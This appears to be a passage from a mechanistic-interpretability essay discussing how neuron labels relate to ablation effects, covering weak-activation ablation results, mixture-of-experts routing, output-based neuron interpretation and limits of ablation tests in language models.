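A label based on a neuron's strongest activations would cover most of what an ablation could damage if neurons affected the model only when they fired strongly. Tigges and colleagues tested that condition by zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each token, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. From a starting loss of 2 nats, that would be a rise of 0.058 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%.

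Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many groups of neurons, called experts. A router chooses a few experts to run for each token. The 92.2% refers only to these chosen experts, where Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons. They left unchanged one further expert that is active at every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that with this expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

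inneratom-ai then applied the same limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-group models. Larger models thus rely on a smaller fraction of their neurons at any token, but a full explanation of one prediction would involve many more of them.

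The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Like any silent neuron, a neuron in an unchosen expert contributes nothing, so ablating it has no effect at that token. inneratom-ai measured selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models, using only the tokens that the router sent to each expert. Sorting the same tokens with a general-purpose clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so the sorting produced much of the selectivity. No one has yet run this test on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity. inneratom-ai has also announced a test of the 90% estimate.

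### Judging neurons by what they write

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted neurons by what each one contributed to the model's output. They tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

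One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activating text doesn't include "John". The neuron has the same simple output in both cases, although the two triggers seem unrelated in subject matter. It produces this output by firing negatively, which subtracts its write direction, so a description that ignored the sign would give the opposite of its actual output.

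The 1% figure seems to conflict with Avrahamy and colleagues' finding that one neuron's output often combines several channels, all of which contribute whenever the neuron fires. Both can be right if a neuron's channels are usually related, or if only one of them matters much in any context. A neuron could also contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, but never both at once.

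Choosing neurons by both what activates them and what they output seems to work reasonably well in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Their chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, the neurons performed about as well as trained methods.

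### What a single main trigger implies about ablation

If the 90% estimate is right and a neuron has one pole that fires strongly only on text about ships, zeroing the neuron's activations should do most of its damage in passages about ships. An experimenter can use this prediction to decide where to look for the target effect and to identify passages that are unlikely to be damaged. The prediction follows from the trigger alone, for the reason given in the case of silent neurons.

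Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, while most ablations remove the whole neuron. If the negative pole of the ship neuron fires on recipes, the audit could count two poles with one function each, but zeroing the neuron would affect the model's handling of both ships and recipes. Zeroing only the positive activations would ablate the ship pole alone.

The weak activations can also add up to more than the strong ones. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens, the ship pole has an activation of 10 on one token about ships and 0.5 on 100 tokens about various other subjects. Zero ablation then removes a total of 10 along w from the text about ships and 50 from everything else. A rater who looked only at the strongest activations would still say that the neuron is about ships. The 100 small changes may well be harmless, since loss rose only slightly when Tigges and colleagues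 removed weak activations, but an average over general text can hide a larger effect on one behaviour.

The audit also depends on the text the raters saw. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) stresses that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how models will behave in unexpected situations. A trigger that never occurs in the audited text would not appear in the label, and an ablation test on similar text would also miss its effects.

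Ablating a neuron that activates on only one subject may not damage the model's output on that subject. Quirke and colleagues found 229 German-detecting neurons in a small model, and most had no noticeable effect when ablated. Other neurons might write the same signal, or later layers might compensate for its loss.

Removing a neuron's output direction w from the whole model may also affect text that doesn't activate that neuron. For example, if w raises the probability of "captain", other neurons that fire on text about football or the army may also write along w. Removing w could then make "captain" less likely in that text.
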